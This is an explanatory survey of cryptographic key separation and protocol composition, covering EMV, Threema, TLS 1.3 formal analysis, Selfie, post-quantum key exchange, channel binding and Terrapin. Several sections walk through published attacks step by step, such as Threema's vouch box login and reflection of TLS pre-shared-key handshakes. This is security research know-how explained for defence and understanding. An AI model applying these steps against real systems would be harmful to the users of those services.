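The first digit of the name, which is 0 for every signature and 1 for every ciphertext, is essential. Without it, an attacker who saw a ciphertext could ask the key's owner to sign the text v, and the signature would be the key that decrypts the ciphertext.

The same paper gives a more efficient scheme that uses the same prefix. At a standard security level, its public key is 1,280 bits, compared with 1,792 bits for the best pair of separate keys that the researchers found, a saving of 64 bytes. Signatures and ciphertexts are the same size either way. The scheme requires pairings, an advanced kind of elliptic-curve operation. Paterson and colleagues left open whether RSA or ordinary Diffie-Hellman techniques could achieve the same without a random oracle.

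### Payment cards

EMV, the worldwide standard for chip payment cards, lets a card use one RSA key pair for both encryption and signatures. The terminal can encrypt the customer's PIN for the card, and the card signs transaction data. Sharing the key saves memory and avoids a second certificate, but EMV's RSA algorithms were older designs with no proof that they were secure when used with the same key.

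Degabriele, Lehmann and colleagues (2011), in *On the Joint Security of Encryption and Signature in EMV*, found an attack on payment cards that use one key for both purposes. An attacker who can learn even part of the result when the card decrypts ciphertexts of the attacker's choosing can forge the card's signature on any message. The researchers also worked out how an attacker could use this in a shop to complete an offline purchase without knowing the PIN, by putting a "wedge", a small device that can alter messages, between the card and the terminal. The terminal doesn't contact the bank during an offline purchase, so it depends on the card's signature.

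Degabriele and colleagues call the attack theoretical, and it is not evidence that criminals were robbing cardholders this way. They also proved that the elliptic-curve algorithms then planned for EMV are secure with a single key pair, so the attack is not an argument against all key sharing. The RSA version lacked a padding method suited to both uses, such as the one Coron and colleagues had published nine years earlier.

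### Threema: a text message that logs the attacker in

Threema is a Swiss messaging app with more than 10 million users, including the Swiss government and army. In *Three Lessons From Threema*, Paterson, Scarlata and Truong (2023) found that the app's protocol for encrypting messages between users and its protocol for logging in to Threema's server interfered with each other. Threema had commissioned two security audits, but they confirmed only that the cryptography in the software matched its published description.

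Both protocols used the user's single long-term private key. To encrypt a message for Bob, Alice's app combined her private key with Bob's public key by Diffie-Hellman and used the result as the encryption key. To log in, the app did the same with the server's public key, then used the resulting key to encrypt a temporary 32-byte public key it had created for the connection. The server accepted this ciphertext, called the "vouch box", as proof that the temporary key belonged to Alice.

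An attacker could get Alice to produce a vouch box for the attacker's own temporary key:

1. The attacker registers a Threema account with the server's public key. Threema's paid service for companies didn't check whether customers knew the matching private key. Alice's app now encrypts messages to this account under the same key that it uses to log in.
2. The attacker searches for a temporary key pair whose public key looks like a short text message. Threema put the byte 01 before a text and added between 1 and 254 bytes of padding after it. A single byte of padding also has the value 01.
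3. The attacker persuades Alice to send the 30 characters in the middle as a message, for example by presenting them as a code that wins a prize.
4. If Alice's app happens to choose one byte of padding, the encrypted message is a valid vouch box. The attacker presents it to the server and logs in as Alice.

```
Alice's text message:        01 | 30 printable characters | 01
Attacker's temporary key:    01 | the same 30 bytes       | 01
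```

Step 2 took about 2^50 attempts. The work was spread over several computing clusters and would have taken one processor core roughly 8,100 days. The attacker has to do this only once, because the same key works against every user. Step 4 succeeds for only one message in 254, so Alice would probably have to send the code many times. After one success, the attacker could log in as her indefinitely. The attacker couldn't read her messages, but could see who wrote to her and when, and delete messages before she received them.

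Threema reported that no customer of its paid service had ever registered the server's key, so this version of the attack had probably never been used.

The researchers also rediscovered an earlier flaw of the same kind. When a user registered, the server sent a public key and a text, and the app encrypted the text to prove that it held the user's private key. When Alice registered, a malicious server could send Bob's public key and a text of its choice, and get back what looked like a genuine message from Alice to Bob. Threema had fixed this in 2021 by making the app accept only texts whose first byte matched no real message type. That byte worked as a label separating registration from messaging, but messages and logins still used the same key, and the vouch box attack remained possible.

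### Disjoint encryption and protocol tags

A general remedy has to separate every pair of protocols that share a key. *Protocol Independence through Disjoint Encryption* (Guttman and Thayer, 2000) proves in the symbolic model that if two protocols never handle the same encrypted messages, any secrecy or authentication goal the first achieves alone still holds when the second runs alongside it. Designers can meet this condition by using separate keys, which Guttman and Thayer describe as possibly expensive or hard to arrange, or by adding a number that identifies the protocol to every text before encrypting it.

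The theorem allows some useful exceptions. Both protocols may handle the same certificates, for example, because their contents are public. They may also share tickets that contain secret keys, as long as the second protocol doesn't extract the secrets and send them on in a new form.

Guttman and Thayer applied the theorem to the Neuman-Stubblebine protocol, which has one part for a first login and another for returning users. In the first part, Alice proves that she knows a session key by encrypting Bob's random number under it. In the second part, each side encrypts the other's random number in the same format, so an attacker could use a run of the second part to complete a first login in which Alice did not participate. The repaired version puts two random numbers into one of these messages and Alice's name into the other. The two parts then share only the tickets, and the theorem applies.

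Cortier and Delaune's *Safely composing security protocols* (2008) made the condition easier to check. Guttman and Thayer's version has to hold for every message in every possible run, including encrypted contents that a recipient forwards but cannot decrypt. Cortier and Delaune showed that comparing the written specifications is enough. No encrypted part of a message in one protocol may have a form that could match an encrypted part in the other, and neither protocol may send a long-term secret key as message content, even encrypted. A designer can meet the first requirement by putting the protocol's name into everything it encrypts, signs or hashes, which is called tagging.

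These theorems treat encryption as perfect. Guttman and Thayer also assume that different operations never produce the same message. Malladi (2010), in *Protocol indepedence through disjoint encryption under Exclusive-OR*, proved a similar result for protocols that combine messages with exclusive-or, a common operation that violates this assumption. But none of these results covers an attacker who changes an RSA ciphertext by multiplication, as in DROWN.

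### Labelled key derivation

Engineers often put the label into the key instead of the message. Threema's repair did this by adding a derivation step with different labels. In simplified form:

```
login key     = KDF(shared secret, "login")
message key   = KDF(shared secret, "message")
```

The key derivation function (KDF) plays the same role here as the labelled PRF in TLS 1.2. A tag protects a message only if the recipient checks it, whereas a message encrypted under the wrong derived key fails to decrypt. Threema also added a random value from the server to each vouch box, so an old box is useless in a new login.

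Paterson, Scarlata and Truong add the condition that no protocol may use the original shared secret directly. If one did, a leak in that protocol would expose all the keys derived from the secret.

Labelled derivation works for shared secrets but helps little with a server's signing key. Each certificate contains one public key, so a server that derived several private keys from a common secret would need a certificate for each. Protocols that sign with the same key have to include the label in the signed text, as SSH does with its cipher suites.

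### When an older protocol ignores the label

Cortier and Delaune promise safety beside other protocols only "provided that these other protocols are also tagged". Their own example shows why. Suppose that the designers of a new protocol add the tag 1 to its encrypted messages, but Bob still runs an older, untagged protocol with the same key:

```
New protocol:    Alice sends Bob:    {1, secret} encrypted for Bob
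Old protocol:    anyone sends Bob:   {number} encrypted for Bob
                 Bob replies:        number
```

The attacker copies Alice's message and sends it to Bob as part of the old protocol. Bob decrypts it and returns "1, secret", because his old software treats the 1 as part of the number.

The same thing happened in DROWN. The version number at the start of a TLS premaster secret could serve as a tag, but SSLv2 servers don't check for it.

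Labels in signed texts have the same limit. In the EMV attack the forger can choose the whole message, so the forger would include whatever label the terminal expected. Threema could repair its protocols because it controlled both the app and the server. If the server had kept accepting old vouch boxes, the attack would still have worked against anyone whose app encrypted messages in the old way. Once an old protocol misuses a key, new protocols need a different key, or the operator has to switch off the old protocol.

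### Is sharing worth the risk?

According to Paterson and colleagues, using one key pair instead of two saves storage, requires only one certificate, leaves the recipient fewer certificates to verify, and reduces the amount of cryptographic code on the device. These savings can decide whether a design fits on a cheap smart card. But encryption and signing keys may need different lifetimes or levels of protection. A company may want a backup of an employee's decryption key so that it can still read old files, but a backup of the signing key would let someone else sign in the employee's name.

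Phones and web servers have so much memory that the 64 bytes saved by the most efficient scheme of 2011 would make no difference. People share keys on these machines because a second key means more certificates to request, install and renew. This is the weakest reason for sharing from a security point of view, because an administrator who copies a key to save work rarely knows every protocol that will use it.

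Sharing a key between two purposes is easiest to justify when one designer controls every use of the key and a single proof covers all of them. A payment card issuer can meet that condition because it decides what software the card runs. A web server operator usually can't, because someone may install the same key on a mail server that uses it in a third way, and a joint proof for the first two uses then gives no guarantee.

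## Did formal analysis during design protect TLS 1.3?

The IETF published every version of TLS up to 1.2 before researchers had proved much about it, and repaired each one as attacks appeared. For TLS 1.3, it asked academics to analyse the drafts first. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, a doctoral thesis, describes this "analysis-prior-to-deployment" approach as a sharp contrast to all previous versions. The new protocol needed the scrutiny because its two main aims, removing broken cryptography and making the handshake faster, could conflict, as Blanchet (2017) points out in *TLS 1.3 Verification*.

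The first analyses, in 2015, covered draft 5. The protocol was still changing, so a large revision could make a proof out of date within months. The IETF published the final standard in August 2018, after 28 drafts.

### Keys that depend on the transcript

In TLS 1.2, one master secret produces all the traffic keys, and the Finished messages already use those keys. TLS 1.3 instead builds up its secrets in stages with a key derivation function called HKDF. One operation, Extract, mixes a new secret into the previous one. The other, Expand, takes a secret, a label and a hash of the transcript so far, and produces a key:

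| Purpose of the keys | Secrets mixed in so far | Labels | Transcript covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early data from the client | Pre-shared key | "c e traffic" | ClientHello |
| Rest of the handshake | Pre-shared key, Diffie-Hellman secret | "c hs traffic", "s hs traffic" | Up to the ServerHello |
| Application data | The same | "c ap traffic", "s ap traffic" | Up to the server's Finished message |
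| Resuming the session later | The same | "res master" | Up to the client's Finished message |

A pre-shared key (PSK) is a secret that both sides already hold, usually from an earlier session. In a first connection, zeros take its place.

In TLS 1.3, the keys for application data depend on the server's certificate, which blocks the first step of the triple handshake attack. The extended master secret also blocks this step in TLS 1.2.

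Because TLS 1.3 has separate handshake keys, it also doesn't need ACCE, the special security definition that TLS 1.2 required. The Finished message in TLS 1.3 uses the handshake keys, so it reveals nothing about the application keys, and proofs can use the usual definition of secure key exchange again. Rescorla lists easier analysis among the reasons for the redesign.

The designers also removed RSA key exchange, renegotiation, compression and Diffie-Hellman groups chosen by the server. But *TLS 1.3*, a 2016 slide deck, lists a requirement that the new version "must work with the same certificates" as the old ones. A server could therefore keep using one RSA key for TLS 1.3 signatures and TLS 1.2 decryption, the combination that Jager, Schwenk and Somorovsky had attacked in 2015.

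### What each analysis covered

*A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues, 2021) completed a series of computational proofs that began with draft 5. It treats the handshake as a multi-stage key exchange, lists the properties of each key in the table above, and proves that each key has them. These properties include whether the client has been authenticated yet and whether an attacker can replay the messages that produce the key.

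Cremers, Horvat and colleagues used the Tamarin prover to analyze draft 10 in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (2016). Their symbolic model allows any number of simultaneous connections and lets clients and servers move freely between full handshakes, resumption and early data. Tamarin could not find the proofs unaided, so the researchers inspected its partial attempts and supplied intermediate results. In 2017, they built a new model of draft 21.

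Also in 2017, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Bruno Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi analysed draft 18 in the symbolic model with ProVerif and in the computational model with CryptoVerif. Their ProVerif model came closest to real deployments because it included servers that still accepted TLS 1.2 and attackers who could break weak algorithms.

| Analysis | Method | Drafts | Notable features covered | Left out |
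|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowling and colleagues | Computational proofs by hand | 5, 10 and the final version | Full handshake, resumption, early data | Older versions using the same key |
| Cremers and colleagues, 2016 | Tamarin | 10 | The same, in any combination, plus late client login | Older versions, downgrades |
| Cremers and colleagues, 2017 | Tamarin | 21 | Nearly the whole handshake | Error messages; details of data encryption |
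| Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi | ProVerif, CryptoVerif | 18 | TLS 1.2 alongside TLS 1.3, weak algorithms | Late client login |

*It Takes a Village* (2025), a survey of formal protocol specifications, reports that the 2017 Tamarin analysis found behaviour that weakened authentication in some implementations. A server may ask for a client certificate, reject the one it receives, and continue the connection as if the client were anonymous. TLS 1.3 does not tell the client whether the server accepted its certificate. The client program might then send data believing that the server has linked the connection to the right account. The designers kept this behaviour, and the standard leaves applications to confirm logins themselves.

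*TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin*, the notes published with the model, states that the model omits error messages and treats all encrypted data as authenticated chunks. The theorems therefore could not have ruled out an attack like Lucky 13, which depended on how a server handled errors.

After TLS 1.3 was published, Davis, Diemert and colleagues gave the first tight proofs for connections that use a pre-shared key, in *On the Concrete Security of TLS 1.3 PSK Mode*. A proof is tight if its guarantee does not weaken much as the number of connections grows. Earlier bounds were so loose that they guaranteed little or nothing for the key sizes people use. The new proofs work for every configuration except a pre-shared key alone with the hash function SHA-384. TLS uses the same hash function in several places without always labelling the inputs, and in that configuration the researchers could not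 show that the uses stay separate. They found no attack, but the gap is a small failure of key separation, a principle TLS 1.3 was designed around.

### The client-impersonation attack of 2016

Without renegotiation, web servers needed another way to ask for a client certificate after a visitor had requested a protected page. The working group proposed letting the client authenticate after the handshake by signing a hash of the handshake messages when the server asked. Cremers and colleagues had already proved that draft 10 met its goals without this feature. When they added it to their model, they found an attack using the Tamarin prover.

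As in the triple handshake attack, Alice visits the attacker's site and is willing to log in there with the same certificate that she uses at her bank:

1. Alice connects to the attacker, and the attacker connects to the bank. The first connection leaves Alice and the attacker with a pre-shared key K1 for later use. The second leaves the attacker and the bank with a different key, K2.
2. Alice resumes her session with K1. The attacker copies the random value from her ClientHello into a new ClientHello and resumes the other session with K2. The label that identifies the key must match too, and the attacker can arrange this because the attacker's server chose Alice's label.
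3. The bank answers with its own random value and a Finished message. The attacker passes on the random value, but computes a new Finished message for Alice with K1. The attacker replaces Alice's Finished message in the same way, using K2.
4. The attacker asks the bank for a protected page. The bank requests a client certificate, and the attacker forwards the request to Alice.
5. Alice signs the hash of the handshake messages. In this draft, the hash left out the Finished messages, which were the only ones that differed. Her signature is therefore valid on the attacker's connection, and the bank accepts the attacker as Alice.

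The attacker is in a stronger position than in the triple handshake attack, where Alice and the bank agreed on new keys during the last handshake and shut the attacker out. Here the attacker knows the keys of both connections throughout, and can keep reading the bank's replies and sending requests in Alice's name.

The attack combines resumption with late login, and neither allows it alone. Resumption skips the certificates, so nothing in the signed messages identified the server. Cremers and colleagues reported the problem to the working group and presented it at a workshop in February 2016. In draft 11, the client's signature also covers the Finished message, which depends on K1 or K2, so a signature made for the attacker is no longer valid on the bank's connection.

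Someone had already suggested that change, but the working group did not know that the security of late login depended on it. The group might have adopted it anyway, but it might also have dropped it later to save computation, since nobody would have had a reason to object.

A later draft added a further safeguard, a MAC called the binder, which a client sends when it offers a pre-shared key. The client computes the binder over the new ClientHello with a key derived from the pre-shared key. A pre-shared key from an earlier session depends on that session's whole transcript, including the server's certificate, so the binder ties the new connection to the original server. Rescorla still warns against clients logging in with certificates when they might share the same pre-shared key and label with two servers.

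### Selfie: a machine that talks to itself

A pre-shared key can come from an earlier TLS session, or an administrator can install one on both machines. Keys installed this way, called external keys, suit small devices that cannot handle certificates. Since only the two machines know the key, each should be able to infer that any valid message it did not write came from the other.

In 2019, seven months after the standard appeared, Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose that two backup machines, A and B, share an external key and that each can act as client or server:

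1. A, acting as a client, sends B a ClientHello with a valid binder.
2. An attacker on the network intercepts the message and sends it back to A, on the port where A accepts connections.
3. A, now also acting as a server, recognises the key, finds the binder correct and replies with a ServerHello and a Finished message.
4. The attacker returns this reply to the client side of A, which accepts it as B's.
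5. A sends a command meant for B, such as "delete last month's files", and A's own server side carries it out.

The attacker never learns the key and cannot read the command. TLS 1.3 uses different keys for the client's and the server's messages, which stops an attacker from echoing a client's messages back to it. That precaution fails here because A also acts as a server and produces genuine server messages. Drucker and Gueron point out that TLS does not require the messages to identify the client and the server explicitly. If the parties used certificates, the name in the certificate would expose the mix-up.

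In *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer*, Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas (2021) attribute the Selfie attack to a gap in the security proofs. Those proofs hold if each key belongs to one client and one server that never swap roles. Neither the standard nor the software enforced this condition, and Drucker and Gueron carried out the attack on OpenSSL connections.

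Kobeissi, who had worked on the ProVerif analysis, thought the omission unsurprising. He argued in a mailing-list message, *selfie attack* (Kobeissi, 2019), that the verification work had concentrated on attacks with much more damaging consequences. Selfie is a narrow attack. It does not affect browsers, which use keys from earlier sessions and don't act as servers. But reflection attacks are among the oldest in the field, and letting one machine play both roles with the same key does not make a model much larger. The researchers had left out the case because they assumed nobody would set up keys that way.

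Official guidance came three years later, with Housley, Hoyland and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS*. They recommend restricting each key to one machine in the client role and one in the server role. Some operators give the same key to a whole group of devices, which is worse, because an attacker can then redirect a connection from any member to any other. For operators who can't avoid this, the IETF standardised a method of deriving a separate key for each pair:

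```
key for A calling B  =  KDF(external key, "client A, server B")
key for B calling A  =  KDF(external key, "client B, server A")
```

This is a simplified form. If the attacker sends A's ClientHello back to A, the server side of A computes a key for some other client calling A, so the binder does not match. The repair derives keys with a label, as in Threema, and here the label is the roles. Every machine that holds the original key must use the new method.

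According to the 2026 edition of the standard, nobody knows of a way to make TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3 produce related outputs when an operator uses the same external key in both, but researchers have done only limited analysis. Rescorla notes that operators can avoid the risk by not reusing the key.

### How much credit belongs to removing features?

TLS 1.3 resists the attacks that were known when its design began mostly because it removed the features they exploited. It has no renegotiation into which an attacker could splice a request, and no export keys to substitute. Engineers could tell from the attacks which features to drop, without a formal proof, and some operators had already disabled those features.

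Formal analysis contributed more where the designers added features. Late login, which replaced part of renegotiation, brought back the problem of attributing one client's request to another until the Tamarin analysis exposed it. Formal analysis also helped with Encrypted Client Hello, an extension that hides the name of the website a client is visiting. Several of its early drafts were open to active attacks. In 2022, Bhargavan, Vincent Cheval and Christopher Wood modelled it in ProVerif, found some of these attacks, and checked that the revised design prevented them.

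The contribution of formal analysis is hard to separate completely from that of simplifying the protocol, because a smaller protocol is also easier to analyse. Tamarin needed considerable help even with the reduced protocol, and would have needed more if TLS 1.3 had kept renegotiation and a long list of old cipher suites.

One addition in TLS 1.3, early data, is risky by design. A returning client can send it with its ClientHello, before the server has contributed anything new to the keys, and an attacker can copy that message and send it again. If Alice's browser sent a payment order this way to a bank whose machines did not share a record of past messages, each machine might carry out the order once. The analysts knew this and listed early data as open to replay in their proofs. Under the standard, clients should therefore send early data only if it is safe to repeat. This makes application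 programmers responsible for meeting an assumption that TLS 1.2 did not require.

Neither removing features nor formal analysis addressed how operators share keys and certificates. ALPACA works against TLS 1.3 as well as older versions. In 2025, seven years after TLS 1.3 was published, Hebrok and colleagues found the session-ticket fault in Apache, which affected TLS 1.3 connections. In the models, a ticket belongs to one server with one set of access rules, which is not true when several sites share a ticket key. Rescorla similarly warns that when equipment decrypts a connection and opens a second one to the real destination, the security analysis applies only to each connection separately.

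### The triage panel

TLS 1.3 has continued to change through extensions, any of which could invalidate the original proofs. In *Proposal* (March 2024), Connolly suggested a panel of experts to check proposed changes. The panel is now called the Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT).

Under the procedure in the IETF TLS Working Group's *tls-fatt*, the chairs decide whether to send a draft to the panel when the group adopts it. They would normally send a change to the key schedule but not a change to the format of a debugging file. The panel usually has a month to say whether the draft needs new analysis and what kind, such as an updated handwritten proof or a machine-checked model. The working group may ignore the advice, and if the panel does not respond in time, the draft proceeds without it.

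The results so far are mixed. Sardar, who carries out such analyses and wants more access to the panel, describes both a success and a problem in *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026). The success was a draft on attestation, in which a machine proves what software it is running. Formal analysis revealed vulnerabilities, and the IETF set up a separate working group to deal with the problem. However, no one had announced a panel contact for a draft on password-based key exchange by the time its authors seemed ready for the final review.

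Another draft lets a connection use a certificate and an external key together. The main standard forbids that combination unless another specification permits it. Rescorla remarks that the extension's original version had received less analysis than TLS 1.3 itself, and Sardar reports that the revised draft passed with a small change and no formal analysis. The draft was an obvious candidate for a full model because the 2016 attack combined pre-shared keys with certificates and Selfie exploited external keys.

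### Post-quantum key exchange

The largest dispute concerns ML-KEM, a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. The existing symbolic proofs of TLS 1.3 don't cover it because they rely on g^(xy) and g^(yx) being equal in Diffie-Hellman, where both sides perform the same steps. In ML-KEM, the client creates a key pair and sends the public key, which the server uses to encrypt a fresh secret.

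Browsers and servers already use a hybrid key exchange, which feeds both an ML-KEM and a Diffie-Hellman secret into the key schedule. The IESG, the body that approves IETF standards, approved the hybrid draft in February 2026. A second draft uses ML-KEM alone. By Sardar's count, about 25 working group members opposed that draft in one round of review, and he asked the chairs to refer it to the panel. The argument against a referral is that a new key exchange fits into an existing slot in TLS and leaves the rest of the protocol unchanged.

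Kobeissi (2026), in *FATT Chance*, supplied the missing analysis without waiting for a referral. He extended the 2017 ProVerif models with an asymmetric key exchange and let the attacker break any component. The hybrid stays secure unless the attacker breaks both parts in the same session. With ML-KEM alone, an attacker who obtains its secret can read the traffic and forge the server's Finished message, so a client completes a handshake that no server completed. Kobeissi also looked for an attack related to Selfie, in which one party acts as both initiator and responder, and found no attack caused by the asymmetry. That result applies to connections where the server authenticates itself and each session has one initiator.

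Preuß Mattsson (2026) replied that many TLS libraries limit how long a handshake may last, so an attacker would have to break ML-KEM almost completely to forge a Finished message in time. The argument is reasonable, but such limits can be unreliable, as Firefox's limit was against Logjam.

Saving space is a weak reason to leave out Diffie-Hellman, because the client's Diffie-Hellman value takes up only 32 bytes, compared with 1,184 for its ML-KEM value (Sardar, 2026, *Analysis of Hybrid Key Establishment and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*). Sardar also warns that the proof for the hybrid assumes software that checks both parts and refuses to continue with only one. The IESG nevertheless invited final comments in July 2026 on publishing the ML-KEM-only version as an informational document.

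A shortage of specialists has limited how many drafts get this kind of analysis, but that may be changing. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents to prove that the machine code of Signal's standard software has the messaging protocol's main security properties. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define "secure", and people still have to judge whether those lines are right. An assumption about who holds a key and in which role, like the one behind the Selfie attack, would be among those lines.

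## What does binding a login to its channel prevent?

In most TLS connections, only the server proves its identity during the handshake. The user logs in afterwards, inside the encrypted connection, with a password, a SIM card or a fingerprint reader. Researchers have often proved the connection and the login secure separately. Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg (2002) showed in *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication Protocols* that an attacker may still be able to relay a user's secure login into a secure connection and log in as that user.

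### A phone login relayed into a tunnel

One of their examples is a Wi-Fi network that lets customers log in with their phone's SIM card. The login protocol, called AKA, uses a secret key stored on the card. The network sends a random challenge, along with a check value that proves the challenge comes from the customer's phone company. The phone computes a response, and both sides derive session keys. PEAP, a protocol then under development, ran logins like this one inside a TLS connection, called a tunnel, in which usually only the server had a certificate.

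The attacker opens a tunnel to the Wi-Fi login server and contacts Alice's phone as an ordinary mobile network would, without a tunnel:

```
Alice's phone              Attacker                Login server
      |                       |<===== TLS tunnel =====>|
      |<----- identity? ------|<------ identity? ------|
      |----- Alice's ID ----->|------ Alice's ID ----->|
      |<----- challenge ------|<------ challenge ------|
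      |------ response ------>|------- response ------>|
      |                       |<== Wi-Fi as "Alice" ==>|
```

The challenge comes from Alice's phone company, so her phone answers it. The server then derives the Wi-Fi keys from the tunnel keys, which the attacker has. The attacker never learns the secret on the SIM card or the session keys that AKA produced.

According to Asokan, Nyberg and Niemi (2003), in *Man-in-the-middle in Tunnelled Authentication*, the attack works only if Alice uses the same credential with and without a tunnel, the tunnel leaves the client anonymous, and the network does not use the keys from the login. Changing either of the first two conditions would defeat the purpose of the design. Companies wanted tunnels so that they could keep using credentials they had already issued, and a client that could identify itself in the tunnel would not need a second login.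 The researchers therefore proposed changing the third by mixing the login's session keys into the Wi-Fi keys, so that the attacker could not compute the Wi-Fi keys. This works for AKA but not for a simple password login that produces no keys.

AKA was sound on its own, and running it inside the tunnel made it weaker. Puthenkulam (2003) lists five protocols proposed at the IETF, including PEAP, that had the same fault. According to *An inconvenient truth about tunneled authentications* (2010), most tunnelled logins were still open to such attacks despite the added bindings. Hartman, Wasserman and Zhang (2013), in *Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP) Mutual Cryptographic Binding*, point out that these bindings mainly protect the server, although clients increasingly rely on information they receive through the tunnel.

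### Giving each channel a name

A more general remedy is channel binding, which Williams (2007), in *On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels*, defined for the IETF. Both ends compute a value that identifies the encrypted channel they are using, and include it in the login. In simplified form:

```
response = MAC(Alice's login key, challenge + channel value)
```

If an attacker relays the login between two channels, Alice uses the value for her channel to the attacker, while the server expects the value for the attacker's channel to the server. Alice's response is therefore wrong, and the attacker can't correct it without her login key.

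Binding a login to its channel works only if an attacker can't make two channels have the same binding value. The attacker is a legitimate participant in both channels and may deviate from the protocol in either, so it isn't enough for the value to differ between honest runs. Williams gives the TLS session identifier as an example of a bad choice. The server picks that identifier, so an attacker who poses as a server can give Alice the same one that the real server assigned to the attacker.

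The IETF has standardised three main values for TLS:

| Name | Value | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| *tls-server-end-point* | A hash of the server's certificate | The certificate, which is the same on every connection |
| *tls-unique* | The first Finished message of the latest handshake | One connection, provided that no other has the same Finished message |
| *tls-exporter* | 32 bytes derived from the connection's secrets under a fixed label | One connection |

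*Channel Bindings for TLS* (Altman, Williams and Zhu, 2010) specified the first two and recommended *tls-unique* except where companies put proxies in front of their servers. A certificate hash still works there, but it cannot distinguish two connections to the same server, or two services that share a certificate.

### Why tls-unique failed

In 2014, the triple handshake attack showed that an attacker could make the Finished messages on its two connections the same by giving two sessions the same master secret and then resuming both. Altman and colleagues had written that these messages would differ because "the attacker cannot force them to be the same".

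Suppose Alice uses the same password at the attacker's site and at her bank, and both use SCRAM, a login method that never sends the password. Once the attacker has synchronised and resumed the two sessions, both connections have the same *tls-unique* value. The attacker forwards the SCRAM messages between Alice and the bank, and the bank accepts the login. Unlike the final handshake in the attack on client certificates, a SCRAM login doesn't change the keys, so the attacker can keep using Alice's account.

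The extended master secret repairs *tls-unique* in TLS 1.2, but *tls-unique* is not defined for TLS 1.3. Whited (2022), in *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3*, explains that the IETF postponed channel bindings because nobody had analysed their safety as part of the main work on TLS 1.3. TLS 1.3 therefore had no standard replacement for *tls-unique* for four years, until *tls-exporter* appeared. Older versions of TLS may use *tls-exporter* only with the extended master secret and without renegotiation.

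Many TLS libraries could already compute the new value. In *RFC 9266*, Neustradamus asked the developers of Mozilla's library to support the standard. Someone replied that the library's existing export function could provide *tls-exporter*, and that they knew of no plans to add *tls-unique*.

Even *tls-exporter* identifies only the connection, not the login on it. If an application runs two logins on one connection, an attacker might be able to replay a message from one in the other. Whited therefore allows only one login per connection and requires the application to close the connection when it has finished.

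### Proving the combination secure

*Verified Contributive Channel Bindings for Compound Authentication* (Delignat-Lavaud, Bhargavan and Pironti, 2015) studies applications that run several authentication protocols one after another, and defines a goal for them called compound authentication. Suppose Alice completes a sequence of protocols, and in at least one of them her partner used an uncompromised credential and the secrets from that run have not leaked. The goal requires that the same partner took part in every run and that the two agree on the details of each. It covers cases where an attacker has stolen a server's certificate key but not the user's password.

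The researchers used ProVerif to test combinations of TLS, SSH and login protocols. ProVerif proved that SCRAM authenticates the user when analysed alone, but found the relay attack when SCRAM ran over TLS with resumption. With the extended master secret, it proved that the combination achieved compound authentication. Each of these two checks took less than half a minute, so finding the flaw earlier would have required putting both protocols into one model, but not much computing time.

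A safe binding has to be contributive, which means that neither party can determine its value alone. RSA key exchange fails this test because only the client chooses the premaster secret. Diffie-Hellman appears to pass because both sides contribute. As in the triple handshake attack, though, an attacker can send a public value with very few different powers, and −1 is not the only one. With p = 31, for example, every power of 5 is 1, 5 or 25:

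```
Attacker sends 5 to both Alice and the server

Alice's secret exponent 4:       5^4 mod 31 = 5
Server's secret exponent 7:      5^7 mod 31 = 5
```

Alice and the server get the same shared secret about one time in three. The VPN protocol IKEv2 rejected the values 0, 1 and −1 but allowed others of this kind, and the researchers found open-source programs that did not check for them. Popular software for the elliptic curve Curve25519 also accepted such values, giving an attacker at least a one-in-eight chance of synchronising two connections. For IKEv2, the researchers proposed deriving the session key from the shared secret and both public values. Alice's public value differs from the server's, so the keys would differ even if the shared secrets matched.

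They also found a weakness in SSH, which can exchange new keys during a connection. SSH ties each later exchange to the first, but not to the one before it. An attacker who has stolen the first session's keys can take over the client's side in the second exchange and then relay the third unchanged, leaving the client and server with different histories of key exchanges. Their fix includes the hash of each exchange in the next, much as RFC 5746 links each TLS handshake to the previous one. Because the attack needs stolen keys, it is far less pressing than the attack on *tls-unique*.

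### Terrapin and the messages SSH left out

Unlike TLS 1.3 servers, SSH servers sign a hash of only selected handshake messages. Williams thought an SSH session identifier made from such a hash would be a suitable channel binding because it covered all the relevant parameters. The hash identifies the connection, but it leaves out optional messages, such as IGNORE, which the recipient discards.

Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, used this gap to delete encrypted messages without being noticed. Each side of an SSH connection counts the messages it sends and receives. After encryption starts, the MAC on each message also covers its number, so a missing message should cause an error. But SSH began counting before encryption started and did not reset the counters. Miller, in *SSH Strict KEX extension*, traces an example in which an attacker adds one message before encryption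 and removes one afterwards:

| Message from the server | Number at the server | Number at the client |
|---|---|---|
| Start of key exchange | 0 | 0 |
| IGNORE, added by the attacker | Not sent | 1 |
| Key exchange reply | 1 | 2 |
| Switch to new keys | 2 | 3 |
| List of extra features, deleted by the attacker | 3 | Not received |
| Login service accepted | 4 | 4 |

Both sides number the last message 4, so its MAC is valid and the client doesn't notice that anything is missing. The attacker has not broken any encryption or learned any keys.

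In most SSH programs, the damage is small. Deleting other early messages usually makes the connection fail, so the main target is the list of extra features. Without that list, a client may turn off OpenSSH's protection against attackers who guess what a user types from keystroke timing. The damage was worse in AsyncSSH, a library with additional bugs, where an attacker with an account on the same server could log the victim into the attacker's account and control what the victim typed there.

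The attack depends on the encryption method, and works best with the popular ChaCha20-Poly1305. In the researchers' internet-wide scan, 71.6% of SSH servers supported a vulnerable method and 63.2% preferred one. Earlier proofs had covered these methods. Slides from an IETF meeting list the 2016 proof by Albrecht and others, along with other analyses, as the reason "we all thought it was safe". According to Bäumer and colleagues, the 2016 proof assumed that both counters were at zero when encryption began, which was not true of real SSH connections. The assumption was hard to spot because the paper omitted the detailed algorithms in which it appeared.

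The designers of TLS 1.3 had nearly made the same mistake. In 2015, Cédric Fournet of the miTLS project described a similar attack on a draft that no longer reset its message numbers when the keys changed. The designers restored the reset, but SSH continued without one for another eight years.

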